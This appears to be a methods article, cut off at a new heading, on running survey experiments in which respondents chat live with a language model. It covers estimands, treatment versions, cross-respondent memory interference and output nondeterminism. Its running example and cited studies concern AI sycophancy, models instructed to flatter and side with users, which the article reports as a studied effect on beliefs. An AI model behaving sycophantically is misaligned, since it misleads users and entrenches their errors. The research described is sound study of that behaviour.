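# Live chat with a language model as a treatment in survey experiments: design, control, checks and analysis

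## What a survey experiment is, and what changes when the stimulus is a live chat

A survey experiment is a survey in which the researcher randomly assigns respondents to see or do different things before all of them answer the same outcome questions. Researchers call the conditions "arms", and what respondents see or do in an arm is the stimulus. For most of the method's history, the stimulus was a text that was the same for everyone in the arm. Some researchers now use a live conversation with a large language model instead, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A chat window opens inside the questionnaire, and the respondent and the model exchange a few messages before the survey continues. Researchers use such studies to learn how people behave with AI systems and how the conversations affect beliefs and choices, but they no longer write the stimulus in advance.

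The chat window is the latest technical addition to survey experiments. Mutz (2011), in *Population-Based Survey Experiments*, dates simple versions of the method to the early years of American survey research, when a "split-ballot" questionnaire could vary one feature of a question. Computer-assisted telephone interviewing then let software assemble many versions at once, and the internet added pictures and video. Mutz uses "population-based survey experiment" only for experiments on a representative sample of the population that a theory is about. The broader term "survey experiment" also covers experiments on volunteers from online panels. The comparison between arms can be sound even if those volunteers don't resemble other people.

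### Four requirements, with a fixed text

The classic stimulus is the vignette. *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* (Atzmüller and Steiner, 2010) describes it as a short description of a situation or person whose features the researcher varies systematically. Suppose every respondent reads about Dana, who tells a chatbot that Mercury is the hottest planet, when it is actually Venus. In one version the chatbot agrees with her, and in the other it points out the mistake. Respondents then say how confident they would be in Dana's place.

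Four things make the gap between the two groups' answers interpretable. The first is random assignment. Chance decides who reads which version, so the groups differ only by chance in age, knowledge of astronomy and everything else. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from the research network EGAP, concludes that the difference in answers is the effect of the difference in conditions, plus some random noise.

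Everyone in an arm must also get the same stimulus. This is so easy with a vignette that researchers rarely mention it. Everyone assigned to the version in which the chatbot agrees reads the same paragraph, and a sceptical reader can find it in the appendix.

Researchers also need evidence that the stimulus worked. Respondents skim or doubt what they read, and a researcher running the study online cannot see this happen. Mutz and Pemantle (2015), in *Standards for Experimental Research*, therefore want most experiments to include a manipulation check, a measure of whether the treatment changed what the researcher meant it to change. They cite an experiment that told respondents that many people believe trade can lower prices. Support for trade did not rise, and the experimenter concluded that the argument was not worth making. But without knowing whether respondents believed the statement,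 the experimenter could not tell whether the argument was useless or the paragraph presenting it was weak. Mutz and Pemantle exempt treatments that are identical to the concept under study. For example, if one message has twice as many words as another, the researcher has varied length whether or not readers notice.

Last, the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance, has to match the design. Researchers often widen it by "clustering", which allows for similarities among people in the same group. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that whether to do this is "in essence a design problem" that depends on how the study sampled people and assigned them. If each respondent in a simple random sample is assigned separately at random, the ordinary formula is enough. If whole classrooms are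 assigned at random, the formula must allow for clustering, because thirty pupils who always get the same version provide less information than thirty people assigned one by one.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model takes in text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the reply.

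The model's input is the conversation so far. A Goldenberg Lab guide to using GPT models in Qualtrics, a survey platform, formats this as a list of messages, each with a role. One role is for the researcher's instructions, one for what the respondent typed and one for the model's earlier replies. *DiSCoKit* (Banks, Stromer-Galley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit for putting chats into surveys. The toolkit uses a model service that retains nothing between turns, so it has to resend the earlier conversation with each new message. It can also send different instructions partway through to change how the model behaves.

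Those instructions are the system prompt, which the respondent does not see. It is the researcher's main way to control the model's replies, but the control is loose. The system prompt is more text at the start of the list, and it shifts the probabilities of what follows. An instruction to agree readily makes a reply more likely to open with "Right" and less likely to open with "Actually", but rules out neither. Banks and colleagues write that system prompts are generally effective but "not guaranteed controls".

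Temperature is a number that sets how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token $i$ a score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the probability of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low $T$ exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. Suppose that only three openings are possible. With hypothetical scores, the probabilities come out like this:

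| First word of the reply | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| "Well" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| "Actually" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

As $T$ approaches zero, the top candidate should always be drawn, though in practice replies can still vary, for reasons covered in "How much of the model's behaviour can be held constant". Early draws matter a good deal because later text depends on them. A reply that opens with "Actually" will probably go on to a correction, which then becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next reply.

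### What researchers gain

Banks and colleagues begin with the limits of two ways to study how people use a conversational system. Researchers could watch a few people at a time in a laboratory, or they could survey many people remotely and rely on what they remembered doing, on activities nobody could track, or on what they imagined they would do. Dana's vignette takes the last approach. It measures what people think their confidence would be, and they may be poor judges of that.

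An embedded chat records what respondents do. The toolkit's database stores every message with a timestamp, an anonymous respondent ID and the experimental arm, so the researcher can compare the conversation with the survey answers. Becker, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research*, used a similar tool to study charismatic leadership, which researchers often study by asking people to imagine a boss. Their participants wrote a social media post while chatting with an "AI leader" that would rate the post and so decide part of their pay. One system prompt called for nine rhetorical techniques associated with charisma, such as metaphors and contrasts, and the other called for a logical, neutral style. The 172 participants in the analysis sent the leader 572 messages.

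The other gain is that the stimulus can respond to the participant. A leaflet cannot ask why the reader disagrees, as Fresh and Shin (2026) point out in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, or change its tone when the reader turns hostile. Costello, Rand and colleagues, in *Integrating Generative AI into Experiments*, describe a study that depended on this, because no single text could have answered the evidence each participant gave. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed, set out their evidence, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of conversation with a model instructed to refute the theory, and rated the belief again.

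A live chat is clearly more realistic than an imagined conversation, but the situation is still artificial. Participants really do converse, but the researcher chooses the topic and pays them to take part. The chats can also be short. In the three studies by Becker and colleagues, participants sent between 2.6 and 5.4 messages on average, and several said they felt rushed.

### The model as stimulus and the model as respondent

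Social researchers now use language models in so many ways that a reader learns very little from the phrase "an experiment with a language model". Behrend and Landers (2025), in *Participant Interactions with Artificial Intelligence*, list five uses in surveys and experiments: research assistant, adaptive content creator, external resource, conversation partner and research confederate. Live-chat experiments belong to the last two. In psychology, a confederate works for the experimenter and plays a part in front of the participant, a job that used to require a trained actor. The distinction between partner and confederate is blurry, because any system prompt that defines an arm gives the model something of a part to play.

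A quite different practice uses the model in place of human respondents. The researcher gives it a profile (age, gender, education), describes an experimental condition, and asks how such a person would respond. These answers are called "silicon samples", or "digital twins" when the profile comes from one real person's earlier answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea to work by Argyle and colleagues, who reproduced aggregate patterns in American political surveys this way. It notes that critics soon found that the answers distorted variation within the population and shifted with the order and labelling of the options.

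Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain why simulated answers cannot simply replace human data in a study meant to confirm a hypothesis. In the largest comparison they review, covering 156 experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Agreement in past studies does not guarantee agreement in the next one. Hullman and colleagues see more promise in statistical methods that combine simulated answers with a sample of human ones and correct for the discrepancy, and they agree that simulation can help in planning a study.

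None of this is an objection to live chat, where the outcome data come from people. The experiment can still show what talking to the model does even if the model resembles no human being, but the text it sends participants has to be right. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025) likewise treats simulated respondents and interactive stimuli as separate contributions, the first to surveys and the second to experiments.

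### A running example

The running example is a hypothetical study with 1,000 respondents. Each answers a factual question, such as which planet is the hottest, and the survey then randomly assigns 500 to each of two arms. Everyone discusses the question with an AI assistant. The assistant's system prompt is an instruction to agree readily with the respondent in one arm and to point out errors in the other. After the chat, respondents answer the question again and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

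There are two outcomes. One is whether a respondent whose first answer was wrong revises it. Since the survey records the first answer before it assigns anyone, the arm cannot have influenced who started out wrong, and comparing only those people across arms is still a randomised comparison, with fewer people in it. The other outcome is confidence, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each arm. If the stimuli were two fixed texts, the standard error of the difference in average confidence would be

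$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{500} + \frac{20^2}{500}} \approx 1.26$$

and a 95% confidence interval would reach about 2.5 points either side of the estimate. Whether 1.26 is still the honest figure for 1,000 different conversations is a matter for "Sample size and standard errors when every conversation differs".

The example is invented, but it closely resembles experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and side with users. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared chatbots with high and low sycophancy and found that the less sycophantic one turned more wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) had participants look for a hidden rule with a chatbot that gave confirming feedback, disconfirming feedback or its default responses. It measured whether participants found the rule and how their confidence changed.

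The largest related study is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Its 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning on a decision, then had no chat, a chat with a baseline model, or a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic. The transcripts show that the instructions made the model more sycophantic. The baseline model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and the instructed model was 59 points more likely. Yet chatting with the baseline model moved people away from their initial leanings, while 82.3% of the 249 researchers in an expert survey had expected the opposite. Researchers therefore can't safely infer a conversation's effect on someone from its transcript.

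In their results, the baseline chat raised confidence on questions with a correct answer by 0.14 standard deviations relative to no chat. In the running example that would be 2.8 points, barely more than the 2.5-point margin. The difference between two chats could easily be smaller than the difference between a chat and no chat.

### Three sources of variation that a fixed text lacks

In the vignette experiment, the arm determines every word. In the chat experiment each reply depends on four things:

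$$\text{reply} = f_v(s, h, u)$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, $h$ is the conversation so far, $u$ is the random draw, and $v$ is the model version and its settings. Fresh and Shin use the term "conversational policy" for the rule that turns the conversation so far into the next message. The researcher assigns each respondent to a policy, and in the running example the two policies differ only in $s$. Within an arm, $h$, $u$ and $v$ can vary.

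Because of the draw, $u$, two respondents in the same arm can send the same message and get different replies, for reasons unrelated to either of them. In the agreeable arm, for example, both might type that it must be Mercury because Mercury is closest to the Sun. One gets a plain endorsement, while the other gets an endorsement and a passing remark about the thick atmosphere of Venus, which may be enough to change an answer.

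The respondents' own messages, which enter through $h$, are more troublesome because they depend on who is typing. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to an arm with an uncivil chatbot and receive the same opening message. The therapist soon calms the exchange down, while the troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates. In the running example, one respondent types "Mercury" and moves on, and another asks the assistant whether it is sure. The second was probably less certain at the start, and so more willing to revise the answer whatever the assistant wrote. Comparing these two respondents would confuse the effect of the conversation with differences between the people (see "Deciding which causal effect the study measures").

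The model, $v$, can change over time. Becker and colleagues warn that companies update and withdraw commercial models, sometimes without announcing it or changing the version number, and they cite work showing that early GPT-4 models behaved quite differently within a few months. If an update arrives halfway through data collection, the comparison between arms stays fair as long as the survey has been filling both at the same time, although the result averages over two different assistants. A researcher who instead ran the agreeable arm one week and the correcting arm the next could not separate the effect of the update from that of the treatment. Someone who repeats the study a year later with exactly the same prompts may also be using a different model.

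## Deciding which causal effect the study measures

"The effect of the chat" can mean several things. In the running example, it could be how being assigned to the agreeable assistant instead of the correcting one affects people's confidence. It could also be the effect of one particular opening line, or of hearing that one is right. These effects can differ in size and even in direction, and randomising who talks to which assistant reveals only some of them. A study's estimand is the exact causal quantity it sets out to estimate. Fresh and Shin define the main estimands for experiments with conversations and list the assumptions needed to estimate each one.

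### Potential outcomes and the assignment effect

Suppose one respondent in the running example would report a confidence of 70 after talking to the agreeable assistant and 60 after talking to the correcting one. These are her potential outcomes, and the effect on her is the 10-point gap between them. Nobody can observe that gap, because she has only one of the two chats. But a study can estimate the average gap across many people.

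Let $Z_i$ be the arm to which the survey assigns respondent $i$, and let $Y_i(z)$ be the outcome that this respondent would have in arm $z$. The assignment effect is

$$\tau_Z = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(z) - Y_i(z')]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over respondents. Many researchers call it the intent-to-treat effect. Everyone counts in the arm that the survey gave them, whatever then happens in the chat. Someone who types one word and moves on counts as much as someone who argues for ten minutes.

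A researcher can estimate this effect by subtracting one arm's average outcome from the other's if four assumptions hold. Consistency means that a respondent's observed outcome is their potential outcome under the treatment they received, which presupposes that "the agreeable arm" refers to something definite. No interference means that a respondent's outcome does not depend on which arm anyone else is in. Ignorable assignment means that the arm is unrelated to respondents' potential outcomes. Positivity means that everyone had some chance of being assigned to either arm. It would fail if one arm's chat window didn't run on phones and the software sent every phone user to the other arm.

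A working randomiser ensures ignorability and positivity. Consistency and no interference are harder to ensure, and statisticians often combine them as the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA. *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, an article on causal models in epidemiology, explains SUTVA as the requirement that each person have only one potential outcome under each condition. This requirement is harder to satisfy when the treatment is a live chat.

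### The therapist and the troll

Fresh and Shin imagine a study of political incivility in which a researcher randomly assigns people to discuss politics with a civil or an uncivil chatbot, then asks what they think of democratic institutions. Two of the participants, a therapist and a troll, are assigned to the uncivil chatbot. The troll provokes it, while the therapist manages to calm it down. This works because models learn from human exchanges and tend to respond to de-escalation much as a person would. A reader of the two transcripts would rate the therapist's conversation as fairly civil and the troll's as extremely uncivil.

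Suppose that half the sample resembles the therapist and half resembles the troll. The numbers below are hypothetical and use a scale from 0 to 100 for trust in democratic institutions.

| Respondents | Trust after the civil chatbot | Trust after the uncivil chatbot | Incivility of the conversation in the uncivil arm (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the therapist | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Like the troll | 40 | 34 | 9 |
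| Everyone | 55 | 51 | 5.5 |

Random assignment puts about the same mix of people into each arm, so comparing the arms gives the true average effect of assignment, $51 - 55 = -4$. A researcher who cares about incivility itself cannot measure its effect by comparing the hostile conversations with the calm ones within the uncivil arm. That comparison gives $34 - 68 = -34$, but the two kinds of people differ by 30 of those 34 points even when the chatbot is civil. A bigger sample would not help, because the hostile conversations would still belong to trolls.

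Randomisation therefore protects only the comparison between whole arms. People in the uncivil arm did not necessarily have an uncivil conversation, and the estimate of −4 includes many therapists for whom the manipulation barely worked. The section "Checking that the model delivered the treatment" covers the effect among people who did receive it, and "Using the transcripts as behavioural data" covers the effects of single messages and of features such as tone.

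### The opening-message effect

One way to get closer to content is to randomise the first message. If $a_0$ and $a_0'$ are two openings, the opening-message effect is

$$\tau_{A_0} = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(a_0) - Y_i(a_0')]$$

Estimating the effect of the opening message requires the same four assumptions. Consistency is easy to satisfy because everyone in an arm reads the same message, as they would in a vignette. Their conversations may differ afterwards, but the message helps cause those differences, so its effect includes them.

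The assistant has to write first, because otherwise its first message is a reply to the respondent. The running study would therefore need a separate version in which the assistant opens with either "Good answer." or "Are you sure?" and then follows the same system prompt for everyone.

Even then, the result is only about those two openings. "Are you sure?" expresses doubt, but it also invites a reply, which "Good answer." does not. Fresh and Shin similarly point out that an uncivil opening may also be more emotional or suggest a different kind of speaker, and randomising whole messages cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of incivility.

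### The policy effect

What the running example actually randomises is the conversational policy, by varying the system prompt. If $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two policies, the policy effect is

$$\tau_\pi = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(\pi) - Y_i(\pi')]$$

Fresh and Shin add a fifth assumption for this effect, called stable and independent policy implementation. It requires that the policy determine how the assistant behaves towards each respondent, and that other people's conversations not change that behaviour.

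The two arms of the running example differ only in the policy, so the difference in outcomes between them estimates both the assignment effect and the policy effect. If the arms also differ in something else, such as the introductory screen, the two effects are no longer the same, because the assignment effect includes that difference too. The two effects also differ if the provider updates the model halfway through the study, because the assignment effect is then not the effect of any single system that somebody could deploy.

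Suppose confidence is 4 points higher in the agreeable arm and, in the separate version, 3 points higher after "Good answer."

| Effect | The authors could write | The authors could not write |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | "Assignment to the agreeable assistant raised confidence by 4 points on average, compared with assignment to the correcting one." | "Hearing that they were right raised people's confidence by 4 points." |
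| Opening message | "Opening with 'Good answer.' and not 'Are you sure?' raised confidence by 3 points with this assistant." | "Praise at the start of a chat raises confidence by 3 points." |
| Policy | "For people like our respondents, replacing this correcting assistant with this agreeable one would raise average confidence by 4 points." | "Agreeable AI makes people more confident." |

### Is there one treatment if no two respondents read the same text?

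A sceptic could object that even the permitted sentences assume too much. If 500 people in the agreeable arm had 500 different conversations, "the agreeable assistant" may be a label for 500 different treatments, and the average over them may not be the effect of any well-defined treatment.

A treatment with a single label can take several concrete forms, called treatment versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a guide to causal analysis in medicine, uses the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start continue for three months and others stop sooner, some add formula, and some use a bottle. These differences may well affect their babies' weight. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes versions from characteristics of the person treated. In surgery, the surgeon's skill is a version,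 while the patient's genes are a characteristic.

A chat treatment has many versions. In the live study in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it over eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The researchers wanted every conversation to be different. The version is also hard to separate from the person, because the person writes half of the conversation. Respondents may also persuade themselves. Fresh and Shin cite psychological research on how people's own statements shape their later beliefs, so someone who types out a defence of Mercury may become more attached to it.

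*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) gives the most useful reply to the sceptic. Suppose a study compares surgery with no surgery, and three surgeons of unequal skill operate. A researcher could treat each surgeon as a separate treatment, but may not know who operated on whom. Even with that information, a patient who has to decide about surgery but cannot choose the surgeon would want to know the average result across surgeons. The average is similarly relevant to a health system, since its best surgeon cannot perform every operation.

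VanderWeele and Hernan therefore give each person a potential outcome for every combination of treatment and version, $Y_i(a, k)$, and let $K_i(a)$ be the version that person $i$ would get under treatment $a$. The overall effect compares everyone under treatment $a$ with everyone under treatment $a'$, with each person getting whichever version would have come their way:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i(a, K_i(a))] - \mathbb{E}[Y_i(a', K_i(a'))]$$

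They prove that a researcher can estimate this without knowing which version anyone received, if the analysis adjusts for everything that influences both the treatment people get and their outcome. That includes anything that influences both the treatment and the version.

They also give an example in which the condition fails. Two health plans each cover half of the population. One plan sends more of its members to surgery and also favours one of two surgeons. The true effect of surgery on the chance of the outcome is 28.6 percentage points, but comparing people who had surgery with people who did not gives 27.1, because more of the surgery patients come from the plan that favours the surgeon with the smaller effect. Assigning surgery at random would remove the bias, even if the health plan still influenced the choice of surgeon.

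In a chat experiment, a coin does decide. A respondent's temperament may shape the conversation and the outcome as much as it likes, because it has no influence on the arm. Write $\pi_z$ for the policy in arm $z$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i \mid Z_i = z] = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(\pi_z) \mid Z_i = z] = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(\pi_z)]$$

The left-hand side is the average outcome in the arm, which the researcher can calculate. The first equality follows from consistency and the second from random assignment. The argument holds even if the transcripts differ.

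The model's random draws add one complication, since the same respondent could have had many different conversations with the same assistant. Knaeble and colleagues recommend stochastic potential outcomes when a treatment has hidden versions: each person has a probability of each outcome and not one fixed outcome. For a chat, this means averaging over every conversation $c$ that the policy could generate with respondent $i$:

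$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i(\pi)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_c \Pr(C_i = c \mid \pi)\, Y_i(c)\right]$$

Here $C_i$ is the respondent's conversation and $Y_i(c)$ is the expected outcome if that conversation is $c$. The researcher sees only one conversation per respondent and never learns how probable each possible conversation was, but averaging outcomes across the arm still gives an unbiased estimate of the mean outcome under that treatment.

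So whether there is one treatment depends on what the researcher names as the treatment. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), an experiment on how the format of a scientific theory affects the code that a model writes from it, shows what a strict claim of one version looks like. Its instructions came from templates that were "byte-identical in every block" of the experiment, so each condition named exactly one intervention. The authors of a chat study can say the same about the system prompt and the settings. If they call the policy the treatment, each arm has one version, and the conversations are among its effects. If they call "an agreeable conversation" the treatment, they have hundreds of versions, and the sceptic is right. (A commercial model that changes without notice weakens even the claim about the policy, which is a problem for "How much of the model's behaviour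 can be held constant".)

### What the average depends on

VanderWeele and Hernan caution that, with this solution, a statement such as "treatment is on average better than control" always refers to how versions were assigned in the study's setting. In a chat, this assignment depends on the policy and on how respondents talk.

A hypothetical calculation for the running example shows how much this can matter. It includes only respondents whose first answer was wrong, and they are of two kinds. Quick respondents type their answer and move on, while askers ask the assistant whether it is sure. Quick respondents revise their answer 60% of the time if the assistant corrects them and 10% of the time if it doesn't. For askers, the figures are 80% and 20%. But askers often get the agreeable assistant to correct them too.

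| Respondents | Corrected by the agreeable assistant | Corrected by the correcting assistant | Revise in the agreeable arm | Revise in the correcting arm | Effect of the correcting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10% | 90% | 15% | 55% | 40 points |
| Askers | 60% | 90% | 56% | 74% | 18 points |

The average effect is about 36 points in a sample with 80% quick respondents and about 25 points in one with 30%, even if both studies use the same model and prompts. Both figures are correct for their samples. If a firmer system prompt lowers the rate at which the model corrects askers in the agreeable arm from 60% to 20%, the effect on askers rises from 18 points to 42, even though the arm is still called "agreeable".

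Researchers can gather evidence on how well such an average applies to other respondents and models, as Conlon and Schwardmann did in their study of sycophantic advice. The effect differed between respondents, with the baseline model moving people further from their initial leanings if they used AI tools at least weekly. To learn how typical their policy was, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The baseline model's sycophancy was close to the average for those models, and the version with extra sycophancy was well above it. This makes the baseline result easier to apply to other models, although the comparison covered only first replies, which are just part of a policy.

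People outside an experiment also choose whether to consult an assistant. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* explains that consistency in practice requires a treatment to lead to the same outcome whether people choose it or are simply given it, which often isn't so. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before each decision whether they would like to discuss it with an AI. They found no sign that participants wanted this more in the tasks where talking to the AI was more polarising. That is reassuring for their setting, but other studies would have to ask their own participants.

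Treatment may also beat control on average even though some rarely used version of control would do better than both if everyone received it, as VanderWeele and Hernan point out. For example, the agreeable assistant may occasionally endorse an answer and then mention the thick atmosphere of Venus, and this gentle approach may change more minds than a blunt correction. Comparing the average outcomes of the two arms would not reveal that.

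### Choosing a system and testing a theory

The policy effect is the right quantity for anyone deciding which assistant to give people. A school or company can choose a model and a system prompt, but it cannot choose the conversations people will have with the assistant, just as a health system cannot give every patient the same surgeon. An estimate that removed the therapists' habit of calming things down would be less useful for this decision, because real users will include therapists.

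A researcher with a theory about tone may learn much less from the assignment effect. Fresh and Shin argue against settling for it just because it is easy to estimate. Most theories of persuasion or incivility are about what people say to each other, and the system prompt is only a means of changing that. In the running example, suppose that more people revise their answers in the correcting arm. Disagreement may have made them think again, but the correcting assistant also tells people that Venus is hotter, which the agreeable one usually doesn't, and that information might account for all the extra revisions.

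Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows that the two kinds of question can have opposite answers. Compared with no chat, their baseline model brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Instructing the model to be more sycophantic weakened this effect. The first result is relevant to someone deciding whether to offer the baseline assistant, and the second to someone with a theory of sycophancy. Only 2.4% of the experts they surveyed predicted both results. Comparing the instructed model with the baseline does not isolate one ingredient, because the instructed model flattered people more, agreed with them more, and gave a larger share of arguments on their side in most tasks.

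For the running study, it makes sense to report the assignment effect as the main result and to treat any explanation based on agreement as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Adding a third arm, in which the assistant disagrees but offers no facts about the planets, would test that explanation better than reading the transcripts from the two existing arms more closely.

### When one respondent's chat affects another's

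Everything so far assumes no interference between respondents, but a model with memory shared across conversations can badly violate that assumption. Fresh and Shin imagine a chatbot that learns which arguments work on people who distrust elections and then uses them on later respondents. The chatbot's policy for each respondent then depends on who came before.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured how often this happens when a single AI agent serves several people and remembers what it learns from each. In their example, one user asks for a count of last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, which the agent stores. Another user later asks for last year's patients, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number without warning. The researchers ran the same tasks on GPT-4o agents with and without an earlier user's harmless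 request in memory. The earlier request changed the output in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset.

Yang and colleagues wrote earlier requests that could mislead and paired them with related tasks, so these rates would be too high for a typical office. They are less likely to be too high for a survey, because all its respondents discuss the same few questions. Suppose the running study's assistant kept notes across chats. A respondent in the agreeable arm insists that the answer is Mercury, the assistant agrees and stores the claim, and someone in the correcting arm later hears that Mercury is right. The second person no longer has a single potential outcome $Y_i(z)$, because the outcome also depends on the first person's arm. The arms would probably become more alike, and the study would understate the difference between the two policies.

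Giving each arm its own memory would stop this leak between arms, but the 400th respondent in an arm would still chat with a different assistant than the first did. Respondents in the same arm would also no longer be independent of one another, which undermines the usual standard error. Cleaning the memory is unreliable too. When Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite each interaction before storing it, the share of changed outputs fell from 57% to 6% for an agent in a Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% for one that queried a database of patient records.

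Keeping no memory across respondents is much simpler, since the assistant needs only the current respondent's earlier messages. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* describes its 320 requests to a model as independent calls with no memory of one another. It also warns that the data cannot confirm the absence of interference, and states this assumption openly so that readers can reject it. Before launching a chat study, researchers can at least try to detect interference by telling the assistant an invented fact in one session and asking about it in another.

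## How much of the model's behaviour can be held constant

Switching off memory keeps one respondent's chat out of another's, but two people in the same arm can still send the same message and get different replies. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace such differences to several parts of a system. The software draws tokens at random, and the servers compute slightly different probabilities from one run to the next. The program around the model may assemble a different input, and the people using the system type different things. A researcher can fix the assembled input exactly and reduce the other technical variation, though less on a commercial service than on a privately run model. The researcher cannot control what respondents write if the study lets them type.

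### Random draws

At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. With the hypothetical scores used earlier, "Actually" opens one reply in ten at temperature 1 and none at temperature zero. Researchers can also keep the random draws but make them repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a run with the same seed, model, input and numerical environment produces the same output every time. But fixing the seed usually doesn't control how a commercial provider runs its servers.

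By late 2026, several leading commercial models no longer let users set a temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature setting from a request unless they switch off the reasoning these models write before they reply. Developers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so nobody can set a temperature for those two. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers must also leave temperature out of requests to those models, where some values return an error. Claude Opus 5 has the same restriction.

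Google deprecated Gemini's temperature setting on 21 July 2026. According to Schmalbach's *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature*, those two models accept a request containing a temperature but ignore the value. A researcher could request a temperature of zero, get no error message and unknowingly report a setting that never took effect. Sending the same message fifty times at temperature zero and fifty times at a high temperature would reveal the problem, because both sets of replies would vary about equally.

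On such models the researcher can still set how much the model reasons. The default is high effort for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a study that switches from one to the other without specifying the setting changes both the model and the effort level. Anthropic also no longer allows "prefilling", in which the researcher writes the first words of a reply, such as "Actually,", and the model continues from there. Prefilling would have been a simple way to make every reply in the correcting arm start with a correction.

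### Why temperature zero still gives different replies

Suppose the assistant in the running example does accept temperature zero. Two respondents who type the same thing may still read different text. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at this setting as "mostly deterministic". Horace He explains where the remaining variation comes from in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025. The chain of causes runs as follows:

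1. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition.
2. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.
3. A provider's server handles requests from many users together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
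4. The routines that do the arithmetic split up long sums in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. A different batch size can therefore mean a different order of additions.
5. Each token's score shifts slightly as a result. Usually the same token still comes out on top, but when two are nearly tied, the other one may win, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

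He tested this with an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run (Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507). He sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one occurred 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". He then replaced the arithmetic routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

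A common alternative explanation is that the many processors on a chip finish in an unpredictable order. He argues that this plays no part when a language model generates text, noting that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, still attribute part of the variation to the scheduling of parallel operations. Their measurements are useful whichever explanation is right. They ran four models, each on a single chip, and recorded how token probabilities changed between runs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, so a reply in which every word is nearly certain should be quite stable.

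Longer outputs are more likely to vary, because each additional token is another chance for a near-tie between candidate tokens. This is a particular problem for models that reason before replying. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and change the model's accuracy. The number and type of chips also affect the output.

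Because of batching, a respondent's reply depends on how many other people are using the server, some of whom may be in the same study. No content passes between the conversations, so this differs from the interference problem in the previous section. If both arms run at the same time, server load is unrelated to who is in which arm, so the noise cannot bias the comparison. However, it prevents anyone from regenerating a transcript exactly, even with the original prompts and messages.

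Removing the noise takes extra computing time. He timed 1,000 short completions from a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, on one chip. The usual software took 26 seconds, a first deterministic version took 55, and a version with an improved routine took 42. The improved version therefore took about 60% longer than the usual software, which is acceptable for a survey in which 1,000 people send a few messages each. The greater limitation is that the researcher has to run an open-weight model on hardware they control. This rules out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so a study of how those particular assistants affect people has to accept the noise.

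### The wording of the prompt

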